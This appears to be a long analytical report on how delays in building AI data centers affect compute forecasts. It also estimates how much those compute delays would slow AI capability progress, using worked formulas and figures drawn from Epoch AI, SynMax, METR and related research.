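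Land clearing is still a useful early sign. According to SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem*, about half of the projects originally promised for the last quarter of 2025 had cleared land by June 2024, roughly a year and a half ahead. Many of those due in the last quarter of 2027 had not cleared land at a similar point. In January 2026, SynMax had seen no land clearing at 79% of the projects due in 2027.

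The table combines SynMax's results with Epoch AI's projections for five very large sites.

| Stage | Share late | Typical slip | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced, no construction | No good data | No good data | No good data |
| Due within ten months, but too little built to finish in time | 92% of projects, 99% of capacity | About 9 months | No good data |
| Under construction, gigawatt-scale sites | 5 of 5, against Epoch AI's projections | About 3.5 months | No good data |
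| Under construction, other sites | No good data | No good data | No good data |
| Building finished, waiting for equipment or power | No good data | No good data | No good data |
| All stages, due within ten months | 50% of capacity | No good data | No good data |

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that only 25% of the power planned for sites above 100 megawatts will be in active use. This is the closest figure to a cancellation rate for announced projects, but the other 75% includes planned power that goes unused at sites that do open. The share that developers cancel should therefore be well below 75%.

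The gaps for ordinary sites under construction are the most serious, because most of the capacity that can open in the next year is at that stage. Developers could fill them by publishing the status of their projects, but few do. QTS is an exception. It has announced nearly 5 gigawatts since January 2024. According to Latitude Media, about a quarter of that was still under construction early in 2026, though QTS had promised to open it by the end of 2025. SynMax's *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is* explains that the company adjusts its forecast for delays after land clearing and for each owner's record of cancellations, but only paying clients can see the full method.

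## How to discount a compute forecast for delays

A compute forecast that adds up announced projects needs a discount for delays, often a large one. A forecast that extends the growth of compute already delivered doesn't, because that growth already reflects the usual delays and a discount would count them twice.

### Extending the growth of delivered compute

Epoch AI publishes several growth rates for delivered compute, and they measure different things.

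| What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest single site, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| IT power of the largest single site, since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Computing capacity of AI chips overall, latest year | 2.6 times | About 9 months |

The first two rows differ because chips are improving. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives about 1.4, which matches the 40% yearly gain in energy efficiency that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports. A forecast of the world's compute should use the last row, because the largest site can grow faster than the total.

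Suppose developers promise capacity that doubles every 10 months, and every site opens four months late. Delivered capacity then also doubles every 10 months, four months behind the promises. Extending the trend in delivered capacity gives the right forecast, because the trend already includes the delay. A forecaster who delays that forecast by another four months counts the delay twice and gets a figure 24% too low.

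A trend in delivered capacity needs correcting if delays are getting longer. Capacity that doubles every 10 months grows 2.3 times a year. If the average delay grew by two months every year, each calendar year would bring only 10 months of planned growth, and capacity would only double. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives some reason to expect longer delays. It argues that the time from starting a project to using it lengthens with each tenfold increase in scale, and that investors facing uncertain returns will commit money in smaller steps. At the original pace, a tenfold increase takes 33 months. If each tenfold increase added a year to the lead time, it would take 45 months, and the doubling time would rise to nearly 14 months.

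Errors in the growth rate matter more than most delays. Epoch AI fitted its growth rate of 3.3 times a year to only 10 record-setting points, then repeated the fit 1,000 times with random errors added to the dates and capacities. The resulting rates ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Over three years, capacity would grow 12-fold at the lowest rate and 133-fold at the highest. A six-month delay changes the forecast by a factor of only 1.8, even at the seven-month doubling time.

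The record for the largest site also rises in jumps. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projected that the record would return to the trend in late 2027 or early 2028, when QTS's Cedar Rapids site and Meta's Hyperion are completed. The fitted line reaches about 3.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2027. If Colossus 2 still holds the record then, at its present size of about 1.5 million, the line will be more than two and a half times the actual record even if no site is late.

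Extrapolating from the combined total of the sites in a database is riskier still. Epoch AI estimated that its data covered 26% of the world's AI compute at the end of March 2026, and by September it put the figure at 44%. Better coverage alone would have raised the tracked total by about 70% in six months.

### Discounting a list of projects

A list of projects is most useful for the next year or two, since crews have to start work on most large sites at least that far ahead. To turn one into a forecast for a target date:

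1. List every project promised by that date, remove duplicates and convert all the capacities to one unit, such as gigawatts of IT power.
2. Sort the projects by stage: under construction, permitted, or only announced.
3. For each stage, estimate the chance that a project ever opens and how late the ones that open will be.
4. Multiply each project's capacity by its chance of being open on the target date, and add up the results.
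5. Add capacity that is already running, and an allowance for projects that aren't on the list.
6. Cap the total at what the supply of chips and power can support.

As a formula:

capacity at date T = the least of (A + Σ Cᵢ × pᵢ × Fᵢ(T − dᵢ) + U, chip limit, power limit)

A is the capacity already running, and U is the allowance for unlisted projects. Project i has capacity Cᵢ, a chance pᵢ of ever opening, and a promised date dᵢ. Among similar projects that eventually open, Fᵢ(T − dᵢ) is the share whose delay is no longer than the time from the promised date to the target date T. Suppose a project is due six months before the target date, has a 90% chance of ever opening, and is at a stage where 70% of the projects that open are at most six months late. The forecast then includes 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, of its capacity.

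The chip limit has to be in the same unit as the projects. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Abilene at about 824 megawatts of IT power. The site has just over a million H100-equivalents, so a gigawatt of similar halls needs about 1.2 million. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

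If the forecast is a range, the cap should be applied to each scenario before averaging. For example, if the projects have even odds of delivering 6 or 14 gigawatts, and the available chips can fill 10, the two possible outcomes are 6 and 10, which average 8. Averaging the projects first would give 10, and the cap would then have no effect.

### A worked example

Developers have promised 10 gigawatts of new capacity by a certain date. All the percentages in this example are illustrative.

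| Stage | Promised | Chance of opening on time | Expected on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 5 GW | 85% | 4.25 GW |
| Permitted | 3 GW | 40% | 1.20 GW |
| Only announced | 2 GW | 5% | 0.10 GW |
| Total | 10 GW | | 5.55 GW |

SynMax found that 50% of listed American capacity had opened on time by June 2026, which is close to the total. The 85% is reasonable only for sites where enough is already built. It would have been much too high for the five gigawatt-scale sites that all missed Epoch AI's projections.

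The shortfall can also be expressed as time:

equivalent delay = doubling time × log₂(promised ÷ expected)

With capacity doubling every 10 months, this gives a delay of 10 × log₂(10 ÷ 5.55), or about 8.5 months. That figure compares planned new capacity with expected new capacity. If another 10 gigawatts were already running, the planned total would be 20 gigawatts and the expected total 15.55, so total capacity would be only 3.6 months behind. Anyone quoting a delay in months should say whether it refers to new or total capacity.

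Moving all 10 gigawatts back by 8.5 months would be wrong, because some of the projects will never open. Suppose the chances of opening no more than a year after the target date are 95%, 65% and 15%, and the chances of ever opening are 97%, 80% and 35%. The expected capacity rises to 7 gigawatts a year after the target date and eventually to 7.95. Of the 4.45 gigawatts missing on the target date, 1.45 arrive within a year, 0.95 arrive later, and 2.05 never arrive.

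The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Expected on time | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance for sites under construction | 60% to 95% | 4.3 to 6.05 GW | 12 to 7 months |
| Chance for permitted sites | 20% to 60% | 4.95 to 6.15 GW | 10 to 7 months |
| Chance for announced sites | 0% to 20% | 5.45 to 5.85 GW | 9 to 8 months |
| Doubling time | 7 to 12 months | 5.55 GW | 6 to 10 months |
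| Unlisted projects | 0 to 4.8 GW | 5.55 to 10.35 GW | 8.5 months to none |

Unlisted projects matter most. The 4.8 gigawatts at the top of that range come from SynMax's comparison, in which projects missing from an 11-gigawatt list added 5.3 gigawatts within ten months. At that rate, unlisted projects offset all the late capacity in this example. The allowance for them should be smaller for a list built from satellite images, which misses less, and larger for a forecast date several years away.

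Among the listed projects, the chance assigned to sites under construction affects the forecast most. Sorting projects into the right groups matters almost as much. Counting one gigawatt as under construction when it has only a permit adds 0.45 gigawatts to the forecast, the same as raising the chance for all sites under construction by nine percentage points. The chance assigned to announced projects barely changes the result, though it gets most of the attention in arguments about "phantom" data centers.

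Some published lists already reflect part of this process. Epoch AI includes a planned site only when construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, so its list still needs a discount, but a lighter one than a list of press releases. Its five largest planned sites total 9.1 gigawatts of IT power, all due by the end of 2028. One of them, Project Jupiter, accounts for 1.75 gigawatts. At a 15% chance of having the full campus running by then, its expected contribution falls by about 1.5 gigawatts, or 16% of the total for all five.

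### Why delays don't average out

If sites are late for unrelated reasons, a forecast covering many of them is more reliable than a forecast for one. Bad weather or a local dispute in Texas doesn't delay a site in Ohio, though Song and colleagues report that friction with residents has led some developers to abandon projects.

Other problems affect many sites at once. Three manufacturers have about 85% of the gas turbine market, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025). A transformer shortage delays grid connections in many places, and a flaw in one Nvidia chip can delay dozens of data halls, as Blackwell's did in 2024.

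Suppose ten one-gigawatt sites each have an 85% chance of opening on time. In one version, the sites are independent. In the other, there is a 20% chance of a problem that affects all of them. Each site's chance of opening on time is 45% if the problem occurs and 95% if it doesn't, which still averages 85%.

| | Independent sites | With a shared problem |
|---|---|---|
| Expected capacity | 8.5 GW | 8.5 GW |
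| Standard deviation, ten sites of 1 GW | 1.1 GW | 2.2 GW |
| Standard deviation, 100 sites of 0.1 GW | 0.4 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Chance that at most five of the ten open on time | 1% | 15% |

Splitting the capacity among 100 smaller sites removes most of the uncertainty if their delays are independent, but almost none if the sites share a problem, such as a turbine shortage or a chip flaw. Each run of a pipeline simulation should therefore determine whether the shared problem occurs before drawing each site's outcome.

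Grid capacity is probably the shared problem with the best estimate. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (2026) cites an estimate that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-center capacity planned worldwide by 2030. That is within the range of 18% to 27% of new capacity that Qu and colleagues' model implies. If that 20% missed the target date and the rest opened on time, the loss would equal about three months of growth at a 10-month doubling time.

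A shortage of financing could affect more projects than any equipment shortage, including projects nobody has announced yet. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money. But Epoch AI later concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

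So far, spending has followed its trend closely. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that spending in the first quarter of 2026 was $156.1 billion, against Epoch AI's projection of $155.1 billion. But spending is a poor measure of delays, because companies pay for turbines and concrete long before a site opens. War is harder to model. In April, Epoch AI thought a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the buildout but could slow it and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

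### What softens a delay

A company with a late site loses less compute than the site's size suggests if it can find capacity elsewhere. It can move some work to its other sites, particularly generating synthetic data or serving users, which doesn't need one huge cluster. It can also extend a training run, though only to a limited degree. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* notes that many runs already exceed 100 days, and that developers want short cycles because methods improve so quickly.

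Renting adds to a company's compute but not to the world's, so it belongs only in a forecast for a single company. A leading developer has room to expand this way, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But renting may be expensive. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it.

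Training one model across several sites could make any single site less important. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with spare capacity. Every site holds a copy of the model and processes its share of each batch of data. The sites then exchange their calculated adjustments over 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber and update their copies. Processing a batch takes nearly five seconds and the exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what it would cost to build the data centers.

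In that design, each site does work in proportion to its computing capacity. If one average site opened late, the other 22 could start without it, provided the fiber was in place, and the run would take about 4.5% longer. A run at a single 10-gigawatt campus couldn't start until the campus had power.

Companies have started to train models across linked sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, Nvidia has tested training across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes Microsoft, Google and others as building linked gigawatt-scale sites. Still, Epoch AI expects them to prefer single campuses where they can get the power. More links mean more failures and more complicated software, and fiber that crosses state lines needs its own permits. A forecaster shouldn't assume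 that 23 half-finished sites can work as one training cluster unless someone has built the network between them.

Ordering more capacity than is needed works well against ordinary delays. A company that needs five gigawatts and signs for five one-gigawatt sites, each with an 85% chance of being on time, has only a 44% chance of getting all it needs on time. If it signs for seven, the chance rises to 93%. But with the shared problem from the table above, the chance with seven sites is only 83% overall, and about 15% in a year when the problem occurs.

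The extra orders also make compute harder for everyone else to forecast, because two of those seven gigawatts are insurance that the company may cancel or sublet if the other five open. Ordering extra is sensible for one buyer, but it lengthens the queue for transformers and turbines and worsens the shortage for other buyers.

### How published projections treat delay

Few long-range projections contain an explicit allowance for late projects. Most handle delay through the growth rate they choose or through wide ranges.

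Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* extrapolates the growth in training compute, about fourfold a year, to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030, then examines whether supply could support it. It estimates that 2 to 45 gigawatts of power, spread over several sites, and 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalent chips could be available. The discount is in the power estimate. Developers' plans for 2024 and 2025 implied that data-center capacity would grow 32% a year "if completed on time", but the central estimate assumes 15%. From a base of 40 gigawatts, capacity would reach about 90 gigawatts in 2030 at 15% growth, compared with more than 200 at 32%.

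The 2024 estimate was almost certainly too cautious. After subtracting other uses, its central figure left about 30 gigawatts for AI in the United States in 2030. Epoch AI later estimated that AI data centers worldwide had reached about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, and much of that capacity is American. In the terms of the worked example, the 2024 estimate allowed too little for projects that nobody had announced.

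The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) projects that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. By its estimate, the American buildout can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, enough for the middle of that range but not the top. It also finds that chip production could support a run 100,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030, while the current trend requires one only 10,000 times larger. If compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of 10 takes about 20 months, so chip supply could run well over a year late without holding back the largest runs. The report appears to draw much of this from the same Epoch AI research, so the agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

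Bengio and colleagues give no typical delay. They treat delays as one of the differences between four OECD scenarios. In the scenario where progress slows, bottlenecks in hardware, infrastructure and energy limit scaling, while in the one where progress continues, compute meets no substantial limit before 2030. They also list whether energy, chip production and investment can keep up as a gap in the evidence. This presents the uncertainty honestly, but it doesn't provide a number for 2028 to someone who needs one.

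Shorter forecasts are easier to check against what has happened since. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, counts Abilene at its full planned size of 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. Starting from GPT-4's cluster in 2022, it calculates that the raw compute of a frontier training system grows 160-fold in four years, or 3.55 times a year. Epoch AI's November estimate for Abilene corresponds to roughly 400,000 chips, so the plan seems to have held. One late site has little effect on growth measured over a long period. If Abilene had come four months after the end of those four years, the rate would have been 3.2 times a year instead of 3.55.

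AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from the spring of 2025, projects that the leading company's compute will grow 40-fold by December 2027. A factor of about 10 comes from growth in the world's stock of compute. At Epoch AI's latest measured rate of 2.6 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 29 months, so that part of the forecast needs no faster growth than companies are already delivering. The other factor of four depends largely on the leading company getting a bigger share of the total. Late data centers needn't prevent that, and could help if they belong to the company's rivals.

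A forecaster can check a company's plans against delivered growth in the same way. In April 2026 Epoch AI projected more than 9 gigawatts for OpenAI's Stargate program by 2029, up from the 0.3 gigawatts operating at the time. If "by 2029" means the end of that year, capacity has to double every nine months, slightly faster than the record for a single site. If it means the start, capacity has to double every six and a half months, and the projection needs a much heavier discount.

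### The case that energy won't stop scaling this decade

Epoch AI argues that getting power will add months, not years, to construction times in the United States. It expects American AI data centers to need 30 to 80 gigawatts by 2030 and also tests an aggressive case of 100 gigawatts. American power supply has been flat for decades, which Epoch attributes mainly to flat demand. Electricity prices barely rose after inflation, as one would expect if utilities had no reason to build.

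It then adds up the options. GE Vernova and Siemens alone plan to make more than 200 gigawatts of gas turbines by 2030. Solar installation at the 2024 rate would add 200 gigawatts in five years, equivalent to perhaps 40 gigawatts of steady supply. Data centers that cut their use at peak times could free about 76 gigawatts of existing grid capacity. Buyers can afford this because the chips in a frontier data center cost roughly ten times as much as its power, so electricity would still cost far less than the chips if its price tripled.

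These figures are for what suppliers could provide, and AI companies won't get all of it. The turbines are sold worldwide, and American customers account for only 20% to 40% of the manufacturers' revenue, which leaves 40 to 80 gigawatts for the US. Grid planners would count about 80% of that as reliable, or 32 to 64 gigawatts. If AI gets half of that reliable capacity and half of the solar power, and flexible demand delivers half of its 76 gigawatts, the total is 74 to 90 gigawatts. That falls short of the aggressive case but covers nearly all of the 30-to-80 range, without counting other turbine makers, fuel cells or geothermal plants.

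Flexible demand is the weakest part, and no country has tried it at close to this scale. Epoch AI acknowledges that the 76 gigawatts may be too optimistic, and large technology companies have resisted one grid operator's proposal for mandatory cuts. Gas turbines are hard to get quickly. GE Vernova's order book already extended into 2028 when the article appeared in December 2025, so a developer who needs a turbine sooner has to outbid a customer already in line.

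The argument still looks right about scaling as a whole, because buyers are willing to pay so much for speed and have several ways to get power. But any one site can still be delayed, as Project Jupiter's year without a permit shows. Forecasts for specific dates also have to account for power delays. If power problems added six months to every site, the capacity running on any given date would be about a third lower, even if it kept doubling every 10 months.

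## How much a compute delay slows AI capabilities

If all AI compute arrives six months late but then grows at the planned rate, AI capabilities should be at most six months behind. If compute grows more slowly than planned, capabilities fall further behind every year. A forecaster needs to know which kind of delay to expect and how much AI progress depends on compute.

### A one-time delay and slower growth

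Suppose capability doubles every T months by some measure. A share s of that growth depends on compute, and the rest comes from ideas that need no extra chips. If every chip arrives d months late, the part that depends on compute is where it would have been d months earlier:

doublings by month t = s × (t − d) ÷ T + (1 − s) × t ÷ T = (t − s × d) ÷ T

Capability therefore stays s × d months behind, however far ahead the forecaster looks. If all progress depends on compute, s is 1 and capability is the full d months behind.

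Now suppose the chips arrive on time at first, but compute grows more slowly by a factor of k. The part of progress that depends on it slows by the same factor:

doublings by month t = s × t ÷ (k × T) + (1 − s) × t ÷ T

A level originally due in H months needs H ÷ T doublings. Solving for the time it now takes gives

delay = H ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k) − H

When s is 1, this simplifies to (k − 1) × H. The table compares the two kinds of delay for that case.

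| Level originally due in | All compute six months late | Compute growth slower by a factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months late | 3.6 months late |
| 24 months | 6 months late | 7.2 months late |
| 36 months | 6 months late | 10.8 months late |
| 48 months | 6 months late | 14.4 months late |

Longer construction times can delay new compute by a fixed amount or slow its growth. If a company keeps starting projects on schedule, a constant overrun makes each one late but doesn't slow growth. Growth slows only if the company waits for one project to finish before starting the next, perhaps because it needs the revenue or the same electricians. In that case, if each project doubles the company's compute but takes 13 months instead of ten, compute doubles every 13 months. AI companies start many sites before the previous ones open, so a 30% overrun on every project would probably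 slow growth by less than a factor of 1.3.

### A model of what slower compute growth does

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by their time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how this measure would respond if compute grew more slowly. They used two equations:

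time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is the compute used to train a model, and E is the compute used for experiments. A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods multiply the effect of training compute. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

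Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run algorithms grow λ ÷ β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%. Time horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, so Whitfill and colleagues concluded that γ was constant. Everything in front of g is then constant too, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

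Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45 from two families of open models and took a value of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β from earlier research on OpenAI. With those values, ten times as much training compute would nearly triple the time horizon if algorithms did not improve. Ten times as much compute for both training and experiments would eventually raise it almost eightfold, because the experiments would also produce better algorithms.

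The equations assume that compute causes the growth, which the steady trends can't show, since two quantities can rise together for other reasons. They also assume that only compute limits research, never a shortage of ideas or people. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models that share the same algorithms should fall on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales, and the lines for different model families should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They estimated most of the time horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks.

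A single slope, with a different starting level for each model family and benchmark, explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points. The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, so larger models had less text relative to their size. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive. A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better than the straight line, at 97%.

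### Delays from OpenAI's own spending forecast

To turn this into dates, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, using the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years, they used OpenAI's own spending forecast up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In this projection, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

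| Time horizon | Reliability | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |
| One week, with diminishing returns | 50% | 7 years |

Harder capability levels are delayed more because they come later, when compute is already growing slowly. If growth slows by a factor of k after month m, a level due in month H arrives (k − 1) × (H − m) months late, and a level due before month m isn't late. Diminishing returns raise the compute each level needs, so more of the growth required to reach it happens in the slow years.

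### The same slowdown at today's pace

The paper started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but progress has since become much faster. In January, METR (2026) updated its set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 6.5 months since 2019, but only 4.3 months since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours.

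This largely removes the paper's delay for the one-month milestone. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. At the current pace, AI would reach the milestone around September 2027, before OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow.

The formula still applies to a slowdown that starts now. If compute growth slows by a factor of 1.3, the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to about 4.7. A capability level due in 24 months needs 6.7 doublings, which would take 31 months at the slower rate, so it arrives about seven months late. On the original date, the time horizon is about 940 hours instead of the forecast 2,700. These figures assume that all progress slows exactly as much as compute growth does.

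When progress is faster, a slowdown adds less time to reaching a given capability, but a one-time delay reduces capability more on any given date. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the same 6.7 doublings would have taken nearly four years, and the same slowdown would have added 14 months instead of seven. Being six months behind used to make the time horizon shorter by a factor of 1.8, and now it makes it shorter by a factor of 3.2.

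### Why progress can speed up without faster compute growth

The recent acceleration is evidence against strict proportionality. Time horizons have been growing almost twice as fast as when Whitfill and colleagues wrote. For their model to explain this, growth in training compute would have to have risen from four to five times a year to about 15 to 23 times a year. Epoch AI's latest estimate of growth for AI chips overall is 2.6 times a year. Companies publish little about the training compute of recent models, so the compute used to train some of them may have grown much faster than the total. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested in the spring that the jump in Anthropic's Mythos model came from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute.

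Part of the earlier acceleration may also come from how METR measures difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore pass quickly through that range without improving much. But the best models had already passed it by early 2025, so this can't explain the fast growth since then.

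Better algorithms are a more likely cause. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast algorithms improve, which range from 3- to 10-fold a year. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it directly accounts for about 40% to 60% of the growth in A × C. If improving algorithms took no compute, a six-month delay would set capabilities back by only two and a half to three and a half months.

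But researchers need a lot of chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%. They also cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, by a factor of 2.5 a year compared with 1.5, so some of the gains may appear only with enough compute. A late data center can therefore slow the search for better algorithms as well as the next training run.

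### When AI does the research

AI can now do some research work, which could make progress depend less on new chips. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

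Even this acceleration suggests that compute still matters. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. She used a simple model in which labor and experimental compute are equally important:

research output = √(labor × experimental compute)

Algorithms are only one part of AI progress, so they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Research labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times, because the number of experiments doesn't rise with it. METR (2026) had earlier guessed a lower figure, about 3.5 times. In Cotra's model, a company with 20% less experimental compute than planned does 11% less research, and its researchers would have to work 25% faster to make up for it.

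The square root is an assumption, and the attempt to measure the real relationship was inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 yearly observations of four AI companies to estimate how easily labor can replace compute. When they measured raw compute, the two were good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58 (above 1, one can largely replace the other). When they instead measured how many near-frontier experiments a company had enough compute to run, the elasticity was about zero, so extra labor would not help without more experiments.

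Their data were also weak. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies a ratio of nine to one, though the two sources may define training differently.

When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers in their model, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that research labor grows only 1.6 times a year, the growth rate of OpenAI's staff. If AI made effective labor grow tenfold a year while compute grew 3.3 times, their formula would give a cut of only about 26%.

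That lower figure is based on the assumption that AI labor needs no chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, instead assumes that the supply of AI research labor depends on physical compute and on how efficiently the AI uses it. Under that assumption, a company whose chips are late has fewer AI researchers and runs fewer experiments.

None of these formulas would apply in a software-only singularity, because progress could accelerate on the chips companies already have. In September, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9% and rising. METR later found that the pace of progress had doubled, which makes it more likely that the threshold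 is close. But Anthropic was also adding compute that year, so the finding doesn't show how fast it would have progressed without new chips.

### Moving chips from users to research

A company can also protect its research by serving fewer users. Suppose it expects 100 units of compute and plans to use 60 for customers and 40 for research. If only 80 units arrive on time, it can keep research at 40 by cutting customer use to 40. Research isn't delayed, but the company serves a third less demand and loses revenue that might have paid for its next data center.

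Shifting compute from serving customers to research works better against a one-time delay than against slower growth. Even if the company stopped serving customers altogether, its research compute would double only once, from 40 units to 80. At a ten-month doubling time, that makes up for ten months of missing growth, and then the company has no more compute to shift.

There is little public evidence that companies do this on a large scale. The nearest example is OpenAI's statement, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. Those chips were already part of the research budget, so the statement shows that OpenAI can change priorities quickly, but not that customers lost any capacity.

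### How much of a compute delay to pass on

A reasonable middle estimate is that about 75% of AI progress depends on compute. Training compute accounts for roughly half of progress. If labor and experiments contribute equally to the other half, experiments, which also use compute, add another 25%. The share could be closer to 50% if AI research labor keeps growing much faster than compute, or close to 100% if chips limit that labor too.

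| Share of progress that depends on compute | Delay if all compute is six months late | Delay to a level due in 24 months if compute growth slows by a factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 7.2 months |
| 75% | 4.5 months | 5.0 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 3.1 months |

In these formulas, d should be the delay to total compute, which is usually much shorter than the delay to new sites. It should also be relative to the compute path that the capability forecast assumes. A forecast that extends a past trend in time horizons already includes the usual construction delays.

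Uncertainty about the time horizons can easily be larger than these delays. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the estimates of how long METR's tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which is equivalent to more than four months of progress at the current pace.

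Performance on real work may differ even more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about 18 months of growth at a 3.6-month doubling time. Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one. If that continues, each level of real-world ability will take longer to reach, and a given compute slowdown will delay it by more months.

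### Late data centers and forecasts that were too slow

Many data centers missed their dates in 2025 and 2026, yet most forecasts of AI capabilities over the same period were too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

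| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
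| AI solves a famous open math problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months, a slip ratio between 1 and 3. The AI 2027 scenario, one of the fastest forecasts, was also a little too fast. Events moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, so they took 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as it forecast, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that delay, if any, came from late compute.

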